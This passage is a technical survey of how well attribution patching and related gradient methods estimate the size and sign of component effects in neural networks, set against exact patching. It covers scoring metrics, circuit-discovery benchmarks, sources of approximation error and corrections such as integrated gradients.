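The *mean absolute error* averages $|s_i - t_i|$ over all components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* also uses a *relative error*, which divides the summed absolute error by the summed absolute effects:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum_i |s_i - t_i|}{\sum_i |t_i|}$$

Zhang and Wang use a *top-k relative error*, which is the mean absolute error over the $k$ components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. *Sign agreement* is the share of components with non-zero true effects whose estimates have the right sign.

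The next table gives all of these for the gradient estimates and for three invented sets of estimates. The first multiplies every true effect by ten, the second subtracts 5 from each one, and the third reverses every sign.

| Score | Gradient estimates | True × 10 | True − 5 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, absolute scores | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
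| Pearson correlation | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Slope, true on estimated | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.33 | 12 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Relative error | 100% | 900% | 375% | 200% |
| Sign agreement | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Top-2 relative error | 38% | 675% | 125% | 150% |

Pearson's correlation is 1 even when every estimate is ten times too large. It is also 1 in the "True − 5" column, where every connected input has the wrong sign. The slope in that column is 1 too, so a slope means little without the intercept.

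Scattered errors also flatten the slope, so a slope of 0.25 does not mean that the estimates are four times too large. The gradient estimates add up to 2, which is a quarter of the true total. The fitted line, $1.25 + 0.25s$, is also a poor correction because it would assign an effect of 1.25 to each of the two inputs that have no effect.

The error measures flag all three invented sets as wrong, but they have limitations. If the true effect is 1, estimates of −1 and 3 have the same error, though only −1 would make a reader think the component was harmful. The mean absolute error also shrinks when irrelevant components are included. With 96 unconnected inputs, it would fall from 1.33 to 0.08, while the relative error would stay at 100 per cent. An average also doesn't show how the error is distributed across components. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact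 Measurements*, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error.

Top-k relative error avoids dilution by leaving out most components, so it misses false alarms among them. If the estimate for $e$ were 50 instead of 0, the top-2 error would still be 38 per cent.

Comparing the sum of the scores with the total effect is a weaker check than any of these. Estimates of 2, 1, 1 and 4 for the connected inputs have the right sum, even though the last two are each wrong by 3.

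Sign agreement needs a baseline for comparison. All four true effects here are positive, so a method that labeled every effect positive would score 4 of 4 and beat the gradient. The solution is to score positive and negative reference effects separately and exclude effects too close to zero for their sign to be known.

### The same scores on trained networks

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972 for one robot-control model. The paper takes this to mean that the estimates are close in magnitude as well as in order, but neither correlation can show that the magnitudes are close. The other model's low correlations, 0.089 (Pearson) and 0.097 (Spearman), are more informative because a constant scaling error alone could not produce them.

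Zhang and Wang's results show that a method can order effects well and still estimate their sizes poorly. Their Kendall correlations between attribution patching and exact effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. The highest, for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, means that about 86 per cent of pairs were in the right order. Yet the top-5 relative error for the same model and task was 52 per cent, so the estimates for the five most important components were off by an average of about half the range of true effects.

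Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the uncorrected top-5 error of attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69 per cent. It was 15 to 22 per cent for IOI and 42 to 69 per cent for factual recall, so no single figure would describe the method's accuracy on both tasks.

Few papers score signs. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) does so for a method that estimates how visual concepts affect a model's answers. The paper fine-tuned a model on synthetic images in which a misleading feature correlated with the label to a controlled degree, then measured the feature's effect by intervention. The method found the right sign in 92 per cent of 60 conditions. A baseline that used only correlations, not the model's internals, did so in 18 per cent, which is far worse than chance and means its errors were systematic. However, the 60 conditions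 were ten resamplings of six feature pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent conditions would be.

### Reports that stop at structure

Most tests on models with known circuits supply none of these numbers. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a mask $z$ between 0 and 1 and replace what the edge carries with

$$z \cdot \text{clean} + (1 - z) \cdot \text{corrupted}$$

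The method trains the masks to keep the model's output close to the original while switching off as many edges as possible, then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. It perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr programs, X-Proportion and one that reverses a list.

Perfect recovery on the six-input network would produce four masks of one and two of zero, so an effect of 4 would get the same mask as an effect of 1. The masks before rounding don't estimate effects either, because the penalty on the number of edges pushes them towards zero or one. The result also depends on the replacement value. Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation for the Tracr models, so their X-Proportion circuit includes the position edge that has no effect under resampling. The recovery is still impressive as a structural result, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and misrepresent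 its computation.

For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit and reported each method's edge AUROC. A version of EAP-IG scored highest, at 0.81, and EAP with matched corrupted inputs scored 0.73. Exact edge patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores.

Exact patching gives the best available measurements of single-edge effects, yet its AUROC is below that of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching does not always come first because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because effects measured one edge at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many edges. An AUROC far below 0.5 could also result from a sign convention, as with the six inputs, or from labels that disagree with the network's real effects. An AUROC is not enough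 to distinguish these explanations, but a table of the edges' effects next to their labels would narrow them down.

In ordinary trained networks, circuits with different structures may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models, using input tokens that were rarer or more common in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. A method could therefore find the same computation as a reference circuit but score poorly on overlap with it.

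### Why one faithfulness score is no substitute

Instead of comparing edges with labels, a tester can keep a circuit, replace everything outside it, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define this *faithfulness* as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

where $m$ is the metric. On the six-input network, keeping the four inputs with the largest absolute estimates gives $f = 8/8 = 1$. The score depends only on which parts stay in, so any estimates that select the same four inputs would get the same result.

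Smaller circuits are more informative. If we keep only the input with the highest estimate, we keep $d$ and get $f = 1/8$, while the right choice, $c$, gives 1/2. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges. They summarise the resulting curve with two scores, the area under it and the area between it and 1. Both scores can detect a bad ranking, but neither shows which edge was misjudged or by how much.

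Faithfulness scores also depend on which edges the test keeps. Some tests keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, not just the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also behaves more like the model. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks, including IOI, that had published circuits in pretrained language models. They made alternatives to each known or published circuit by replacing some of its parts, from a single part to 75 per cent of the circuit, with the same number from outside it.

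Geng and colleagues then gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness was how close the circuit's output distribution was to the full model's, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts. The behaviour score was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's (or, for one task, were correct). For the behaviour score, they always replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. For faithfulness, they also tried averages and zeros. They call a pair of circuits *misranked* if the one with the lower behaviour score has the higher faithfulness.

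When both tests used activations from other prompts as replacements, 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of altered circuits were misranked on the four pretrained tasks, and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on the InterpBench tasks. Geng and colleagues then compared circuits produced by discovery methods, including ACDC (the exact-patching search of Conmy and colleagues) and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over edges). The table shows the share of misranked pairs under the same kind of replacement and, in brackets, the average loss in behaviour score from choosing the more faithful circuit.

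| Method | Pretrained tasks | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 7.2% (0.3 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 2.5% (0.1 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 8.4% (0.3 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 16.2% (0.1 points) |

In some comparisons, a worse circuit scored higher than InterpBench's known one. With zeros as the replacement activations, this happened in 71.7 per cent of comparisons for one model, and the more faithful circuit matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. But zeros are an unreliable replacement in InterpBench models. With activations from other prompts, a worse circuit outscored the known one in at most 9.3 per cent of comparisons for any model, and the average loss never exceeded 0.34 points.

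Many of the other reversals are small too. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one answer changes the score by 0.33 points. Some disagreement is also inevitable when one score uses the whole output distribution and the other uses only the top answer. But among altered InterpBench circuits, 1,138 of the 4,787 misrankings with activations from other prompts involved a loss of at least 5 points. Changing the faithfulness metric did not solve the problem, because KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference often all ranked the worse circuit higher.

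Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call *context distortion*, in which replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain. They took 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and reversed 96 of them by restoring the original signals to some of the replaced connections. The search could try up to 50 random restorations for each case and needed only one that worked on both sets of prompts, so the result shows that context can matter but not that it is always the main cause. The behaviour score is also measured with everything outside the circuit replaced, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

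Faithfulness compares whole circuits imperfectly, and even a perfect version would not show that any individual edge's estimated effect has the right size or sign.

### When the order is enough

There is a good case for not scoring size at all when estimates only decide what to test first. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching this way because the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. They sort the components by absolute estimate, patch them exactly in that order, and report the exact effects. An overestimate wastes one test, and the exact value corrects a wrong sign. Like Nanda, they worry mainly about important components ranked too low to be tested.

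They score methods by the computation needed to verify the $K$ components with the largest true effects. On the six-input network, the order of testing is $d$, then $a$ and $b$, then $c$, so finding the largest effect, that of $c$, takes four tests instead of the one that a perfect ranking would need. After four tests, every reported number is exact and the bad estimates do not affect the results, but a report made after three lists effects of 1, 2 and 1 and omits $c$, which supplies half the output.

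So a good AUROC is not enough even for a screen, unless the budget covers every plausible component. Zhang and Wang found that head L4H11 has the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI in GPT-2, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Exact tests of only the top 20 heads would miss it. To estimate how much a screen may have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the untested components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect among them.

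*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compared two ways to use the same amount of computation on one model. The first tested only the neurons with the largest estimates, and the second used some of the tests to correct the remaining estimates. The correction lowered the mean absolute error by 17 to 26 per cent. Both approaches found the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the correction would not have helped someone who wanted only those ten.

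The argument applies only to numbers that someone later verifies. EAP, for example, keeps its top edges without testing them, so the sizes and signs of its scores still need checking.

### A minimum report

Asiaee asks that any reported effect state its distribution of inputs and its distribution of interventions. A report on agreement should do the same for both sets of numbers, say whether the reference is an exact intervention or the value a known mechanism implies, and then give:

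- the estimate and the reference effect for every component, in the units of the metric, as a downloadable file if there are too many to print
- the relative error, which is 100 per cent for a method that scores everything zero
- the slope and intercept, with Pearson's correlation beside them
- sign agreement, counted separately for positive and negative reference effects
- the top-k relative error with the value of $k$, and the worst single miss by name
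- the AUROC, if the true edges are known, and whether the ranking used absolute or signed scores

For the gradient estimates above, the largest error is in $d$, which is estimated at −3 instead of 1, and the intercept is 1.25. For the sign entry, 3 of the 4 positive effects are recovered with the correct sign, and there are no negative effects to test.

A report with room for only two numbers should give the relative error and the sign agreement. Badly scaled estimates are unlikely to have a low relative error, and the sign agreement shows whether the remaining errors would lead a reader to mistake a helpful component for a harmful one.

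## How gradient estimates get sizes and signs wrong

An attribution score estimates an effect from the metric's slope at the clean activation, whereas the exact effect depends on the metric's value at the corrupted activation. You can see the difference by moving one activation from clean to corrupted in ten equal steps, rerunning the model at each step, and plotting the metric. The exact effect is the fall from the first point to the last, and the attribution score is the fall over the same distance along the tangent at the first point. The gap between the tangent and the curve at the corrupted end is the approximation error, and the shape of the curve is often a clue to the cause of that error.

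### Curvature along the patch

Let $\delta$ be the corrupted activation minus the clean one, and $H$ the Hessian of the metric with respect to that activation at the clean run. Zhang and Wang carry the Taylor expansion one term further. With the effect defined as clean minus patched, their result becomes

$$\text{estimate} - \text{effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{L}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

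The first term, half the Hessian quadratic form, measures how much the curve bends at its clean end. The remainder $\Phi$ is the rest of the error, and $L$ bounds how fast the bend can change along the curve. In the six-input network, the first term accounts for the whole error for $b$ and $d$, but only 0.75 of the 3 units missing from $c$.

If the curve bends upwards, the first term is positive and pushes the estimate too high, and if it bends downwards, the estimate tends to be too low. "Too high" and "too low" refer to signed values, so the same error can exaggerate one component's effect and shrink or reverse another's. An error of +1 doubles an effect of 1, makes an effect of −1 look like 0, and turns an effect of −0.5 into an apparent +0.5. The estimate has the wrong sign when the error is larger in magnitude than the effect and has the opposite sign.

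Distance also affects the error. If the corrupted activation is twice as far away in the same direction, the estimate doubles, but the quadratic term grows fourfold and the bound on the remainder eightfold. Zhang and Wang checked the bound by estimating $L$ from three points along each patch. The bound held for 82 per cent of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 small were concentrated in the first layer, where the curvature changed fastest. Three points can easily miss the sharpest change in curvature, so some failures may have occurred only because the estimate of $L$ was too low.

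Syed and colleagues drew curves like these in 2023 for a small four-layer attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings. They looked at the edges with the most extreme scores. Corrupting one of these edges slightly raised the logit difference, so its exact effect was small and negative. The curve rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the straight line overshot it and the estimate was too negative, as the formula predicts for a curve that bends downwards. The other outliers behaved the same way.

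Over all edges, the fit between exact effects and estimates had an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to suggest that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But scatter alone can flatten a slope, and it probably did here. Dividing the slope by the correlation, $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, gives a ratio of about 1.02 between their standard deviations, so the exact effects and the estimates varied by almost the same amount. Attribution patching overestimated the outliers, but it did not necessarily overestimate the effect of a typical edge.

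Even so, EAP found circuits well. It had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of three tasks, and ACDC, the slower exact search, beat it on the third when ACDC used KL divergence. On IOI, only six edges outside the manually identified circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The tests compared the scores with exact patching and the circuits with earlier manual analysis, so neither used a model built to a known mechanism.

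### Saturation

A curve can also start out flat and fall later. Kramár and colleagues identify this as a common reason attribution patching misses important components. It happens when the clean input puts a nonlinear function in a flat region and the corrupted input does not.

The attention softmax is the main example. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid of the match between that key and the query, once the scores of the other positions are fixed. Suppose the metric is four times this weight, and the patch moves the input of the sigmoid from 6 to −1. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, so the exact effect is 2.91. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, and the estimate is

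$$4 \times 0.0025 \times 7 \approx 0.07$$

The gradient estimate is about 42 times too small. The Hessian explains little of the error because the curve is almost straight, as well as almost flat, at its clean end. The quadratic term is −0.24 and the whole error is −2.85, so nearly all of the error is in the remainder.

Saturation can also make an estimate too large. If the input moves from 0 to −7 instead, the patch starts on the steepest part of the sigmoid and ends on a flat part, so the exact effect is 2.00 but the estimate is 7. Kramár and colleagues concentrate on underestimates because they test the highest-scoring components exactly, which exposes any that scored too high. Without that test, overestimates would remain in the published scores. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how common overestimates are.

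Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B, a language model, on a pair of prompts that ask which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. For each head's queries, keys, values and output at every position, they compared the ranking by gradient estimate with the ranking by exact patching. Many of the components that ranked far too low by estimate were queries and keys whose patches changed an attention weight a lot, which fits the explanation that the softmax distorts their estimates. A value vector doesn't pass through its own head's softmax, so that softmax can't distort its estimate. The comparison covers only ranks, and Kramár and colleagues state that they present no evidence on how closely the sizes match.

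Softmax makes attention weights add up to 1, so weight that leaves one position goes to the others. People sometimes blame this redistribution for underestimates too. Zhang and Wang describe a method by Joakim Edin and colleagues that changes the gradient to remove it. Whether the redistribution counts as an error depends on which effect is being estimated. Say two positions hold the same name with scores of 5, and an irrelevant position has a score of 0. Lowering one of the two scores to 0 reduces the total attention on the name by only 0.003, because most of the lost weight moves to the other position with the name. The gradient estimate is 0.008. Lowering both scores reduces the total by 0.330. The gradient estimate is far below this joint effect, but so is the exact effect of a single patch. Most of the shortfall is an interaction effect, so a better approximation to single patches wouldn't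 remove it.

### Paths that cancel

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the two contributions have opposite signs and similar sizes, their total is small, and a modest error in either one can be larger than the total.

Suppose the direct contribution is 3.0 and the indirect contribution is −2.7, so the exact effect is 0.3. The direct estimate is accurate, but the indirect path contains nonlinear steps.

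| Error in the size of the indirect path | Estimated indirect contribution | Estimated effect (exact: 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent too small | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| 10 per cent too large | −2.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 per cent too large | −3.24 | −0.24 |

Cancellation can double an estimated effect, nearly erase it or reverse its sign. Kramár and colleagues discuss the case in which it nearly erases the effect, because their search can't repair that error. A wrong sign would be no surprise for a head like the IOI head L9H6, which has a positive direct effect on the output and a negative total effect.

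To test the explanation, they divided the direct effect by the total effect, which gives 10 in the example above. They looked at the three MLP neurons whose ranks improved most when they blocked the gradient through one later layer at a time. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that have any direct effect. The two high values support the explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

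The clean-to-corrupted curve may not reveal cancellation, because it shows only the total. A better sign is a jump in the estimate when the tester blocks the gradient through a single later layer. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, so it matters less when averaging over many pairs than when explaining a single answer.

### Layer normalisation

Before each attention layer and MLP, most transformers subtract the mean of the residual stream and divide by its standard deviation. Multiplying the stream by a constant therefore leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the stream is zero. Any part of a patch that lies along that direction contributes nothing to the estimate.

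A stream with two numbers is enough to show this. For simplicity, we divide the stream by its Euclidean length without subtracting the mean. Suppose the clean stream is (4, 3), the corrupted stream is (0, 5), and the metric is the first number after division. Both streams have length 5, so the metric goes from 0.8 to 0 and the exact effect is 0.8. The gradient at the clean stream is (0.072, −0.096), and the clean stream minus the corrupted one is (4, −2). The gradient estimate is therefore 0.288 + 0.192 = 0.48, or 60 per cent of the exact effect.

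This should matter most when someone patches the whole stream, because the clean and corrupted streams can point in quite different directions even when their lengths are similar, as in the example. Patching one head's output usually changes only a small part of the stream, and the division is closer to linear over that smaller change.

If normalisation were the main problem, removing it should improve the estimates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one normalisation layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model, until GPT-2 small worked without normalisation. As a control, they fine-tuned an ordinary copy for the same number of steps. They then patched the residual stream before each layer in the denoising direction on 480 IOI prompts, and compared the gradient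 estimates with exact patching.

Removing normalisation did not improve attribution patching's estimates. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over token positions, in units of normalised logit difference. The total was on average 0.026 higher without normalisation than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They conclude that other nonlinear steps probably limit attribution patching.

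That is a reasonable reading for this task, but the model without normalisation differs from GPT-2 small in more than the missing step. The rest of the network adapted during fine-tuning, and Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalisation reduced the share of heads that attend heavily to the first token. Sharper curvature elsewhere could have offset an improvement from removing normalisation.

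Their other comparison, between *direct logit attribution* and the exact direct effect, gave a very different result. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component adds directly to a token's score, keeping the final normalisation fixed at its original scale. The exact direct effect comes from subtracting the component from the final stream and normalising again. For the attention heads, the relative error was 49 per cent in the original GPT-2 small, 58 per cent in the fine-tuned control and 0 in the model without normalisation.

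The zero follows from the algebra, because only the final normalisation stands between the stream and the logits in this calculation, and once it is linear the two methods are the same. The 49 per cent is the informative number. If removing a head changes the scale of the stream by 1 per cent, every logit also changes by roughly 1 per cent, and for a large logit that change can be comparable to the head's own contribution. Much of this would probably cancel in a logit difference, which Baroni and colleagues did not use for this comparison. Both of their tests measure approximation error, one against exact patching and the other against the exact direct effect.

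### Metrics that are flat at the clean run

Sometimes the metric, rather than the network, causes the error. KL divergence from the clean output is the extreme case, because its gradient at the clean run gives an estimate of zero for every component. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a patch makes them equal. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.19, so the effect is −0.19 and the estimate is 0. The error is always positive, and it is easy to spot because all the scores are zero. Taking the gradient at the corrupted run avoids this, but the scores then estimate the effects of denoising.

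A less obvious version affects any squared-error metric. If the model's output is wrong by $e$ and a patch shifts it by $s$, the squared error changes by

$$(e + s)^2 - e^2 = 2es + s^2$$

A gradient gives only the first part, even if the whole network is linear. When the model is almost perfect, $e$ is close to zero and the gradient misses nearly the whole change. The same happens with cross-entropy when the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

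With less extreme outputs, the choice of metric matters less. Zhang and Wang measured 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M and found errors of 33 per cent for a raw logit, 39 per cent for a logit difference and 41 per cent for a log probability. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities added to the error, but most of the error was present without it.

The InterpBench models have confident outputs and tiny gradients, and they provide the only test of gradient methods in this group that uses known mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models and scored each by edge AUROC. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC, which uses exact patches, differed significantly from every other method except EAP-IG, which used ten points between the two inputs.

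The tiny gradients can't fully explain EAP's poor result, since dividing every score by a thousand would leave the AUROC unchanged. The gradients must have shrunk by different amounts on different edges, or had the wrong sign on some. EAP-IG's success is consistent with saturation, because gradients can be large farther along the path even if the clean end is flat. Gupta and colleagues shouldn't infer from the lack of a significant difference that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, because a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference. The test scores only which edges belong to the circuit, so it doesn't use the known mechanisms to check the size or sign of effects.

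### The patched unit or the network after it

A curve may bend because of the patched unit's own nonlinearity or because of the layers that follow. Zhang and Wang argue that the later layers cause most of the bend. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function $f$, they compared the curvature of the metric through the whole network with the curvature of $f$ alone. The network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the curvature of $f$ to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750 per cent.

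These results show that the curvature of $f$ is a poor guide to the error. They don't establish where the error comes from. Let $z$ be the neuron's input and $u = f(z)$ its output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{du}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{du^2}\, f'(z)^2$$

The term with $f''$ is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how strongly the metric responds to its output. The other term is the curvature of the later network. Zhang and Wang compare the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ without that scaling. If $f''$ is 0.5 and the metric rises by 20 for each unit of output, the left-hand side is 10, which is 20 times $f''$, even when everything after the neuron is linear. If the metric's response also varies from neuron to neuron, the correlation between the left-hand side and $f''$ can be close to zero.

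There is a more direct way to separate the two. As Kramár and colleagues point out, patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same exact intervention, but the estimate is better after it, because one nonlinear step is out of the way. Zhang and Wang report the median relative error for both, along with other kinds of component:

| What the patch replaces | Median relative error of attribution patching |
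|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% (Pythia-410M), 5.1% (GPT-2 small), 5.4% (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Neuron after its activation function | 4.3% (Pythia-410M), 6.2% (Pythia-2.8B) |
| Neuron before its activation function | 35.2% (Pythia-410M), 35.4% (Pythia-2.8B), 32.8% (GPT-2 small) |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 45.6% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% (Pythia-410M), 42.1% (GPT-2 small) |

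In Pythia-2.8B, with equal numbers of measurements, the median error fell from 35.4 to 6.2 per cent when the patch moved past the activation function. The later network was the same in both cases, so most of the typical error for these neurons seems to come from their own activation function. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wang's account. Their account does hold for head outputs, MLP layer outputs and the residual stream. These have no nonlinearity of their own at the point of the patch, so all the curvature must come from later in the network.

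When Nanda introduced the method, he said he expected it to do worse on large parts of a network, and the table also supports this. A patch to the whole residual stream changes many numbers at once, usually by a large amount.

### The heads that matter most

The median error over all attention heads hides much larger errors in the few heads that someone would write about. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, the median relative error over all heads was 4.1 per cent, while the top-5 relative error, apparently on the same 55 prompts, was 69 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two figures were 5.4 and 42 per cent. The top-5 error has a different denominator, the range of true effects, but that can't account for such a large gap. The typical head has almost no effect and is nearly linear, so the median is low. One likely reason the estimates are worse for heads with large effects is that their activations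 also tend to change a lot between the two inputs.

Zhang and Wang's uncorrected top-5 errors range from 7 to 69 per cent, but the 7 per cent figure is doubtful. It comes from a task that depends on patching a two-digit number as one token, and Gemma's tokeniser splits such numbers. The next lowest figure is 15 per cent, for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The differences between tasks are also hard to interpret, because the type of corruption changed along with the task. The corruption swapped two names in the IOI prompts, but replaced the third token after the start with a random one in the factual prompts. The much larger errors on factual recall could come from the task, the corruption or both. In a separate check on the heads of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the corruption made a big difference: the median error was 7.4 per cent with random tokens, 16.1 per cent with activations from other prompts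 and 18.3 per cent with zeros.

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head L4H11 in GPT-2 small on IOI by a factor of 4.4. The exact effect has an average size of 0.765, and the estimate is 0.174. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404, which recovers about 0.23 of the missing 0.59. For this head, the supposedly minor remainder is therefore larger than the leading term. Zhang and Wang write that such underestimates are typical of heads with large clean activations.

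Exact patching is the reference for all of these figures. The top-5 error uses absolute differences, so we can't tell from it how many of the important heads had the wrong sign.

### A reversed sign in a robot-control model

Gradient estimates do get signs wrong in trained networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The study altered the instructions with changes such as using synonyms, reversing directions like left and right, or deleting the text. It then patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements, using a squared prediction error as the metric. The reference was exact patching on a subset of layers, so this study also measures approximation error.

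The gradient estimates correlated closely with the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 (Pearson's r = 0.946) but barely in π0.5 (r = 0.089). The worst estimates in π0.5 had the wrong sign. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were roughly between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates were also too small in magnitude by a factor of at least 38.

A mistake in the sign convention doesn't seem to explain the reversed signs. The paper describes the direction of patching in two different ways, but a mismatch between the two calculations should have reversed the sign for every type of instruction, and only the direction instructions were reversed. Those instructions don't explain the low correlation either. Without them, the Pearson correlation rises only to 0.097 and the rank correlation rises from 0.097 to 0.251, so the order improves a little but the sizes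 remain wrong.

The paper is less clear about which layers are affected. In one passage it puts the largest underestimates in the early layers, but in another it describes the estimates as reasonably good there and worse later on. It suggests that a threshold or saturation effect causes the reversed signs, and the near-zero estimates fit that idea. The squared-error metric is another source of curvature. The two models differ in much more than how they take in language, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. It would be more informative to plot the metric along the patch in one of the four layers, starting at the corrupted run, where the study took its gradients. A flat stretch followed by a sharp change would point to saturation. If the curve instead started in one direction and then turned back, the slope was accurate at the starting point but useless for predicting the effect.

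## Correcting the estimates

A gradient estimate goes wrong when the slope changes between the clean and patched activations, so every correction needs more information than the slope at the clean activation. It can use slopes at other points, the curvature at the clean activation, or exact effects measured for a few components. Exact patching takes one forward pass per component, so a correction that needs several passes for each component takes more compute than measuring the effects exactly.

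### Slopes along the path

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the clean end with the average slope over the whole patch. For one component, the procedure is:

1. Choose points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean activation.
2. Set the component to each of these values in a clean run and compute the gradient there.
3. Average the gradients and multiply by the clean activation minus the corrupted one.

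With infinitely many points, this gives

$$\text{effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M\big(a_{\text{corr}} + t\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\big)\, dt$$

which is exact for any smooth metric, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Saturation can't hide an effect, because the path has to cross the steep part of the curve somewhere. But ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes for each component.

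*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which reduces the computation by using the same model runs for every edge. The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five different proportions and runs the model on each blend. For each edge, it averages the gradient at the receiving component's input across the blends, then multiplies that average by the change in the sending component's output. This takes about five times as long as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient of KL divergence is zero only at the clean run.

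Moving all the inputs at once changes the quantity being estimated. In the AND gate, the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages ½ as both inputs go from 0 to 1 together. In the OR gate, the slope is $1 - b$, which also averages ½. These averages are the Shapley values of $a$ in the two gates, whereas its noising effects are 1 in the AND gate and 0 in the OR gate. In a deep network, the results differ further because inner activations don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do.

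This may be why EAP-IG improves some measures of agreement and not others. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's Pearson correlation with the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than EAP's. Its errors in effect size were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all edges was further from the exact one. Its ranking was closer among roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. EAP-IG is therefore better for choosing edges, but there is little evidence that it estimates the sizes of their effects more accurately.

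A simpler variant averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than this variant on just one of the six tasks.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang stay at the clean end and subtract the leading error term from the estimate. With $\delta$ as the corrupted activation minus the clean one and $H$ as the Hessian,

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla M \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

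An activation with 1,000 numbers has a Hessian with a million entries, but the formula uses only the *Hessian-vector product* (HVP) $H\delta$. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ gives the HVP, but this adds a second backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the time per prompt rose from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

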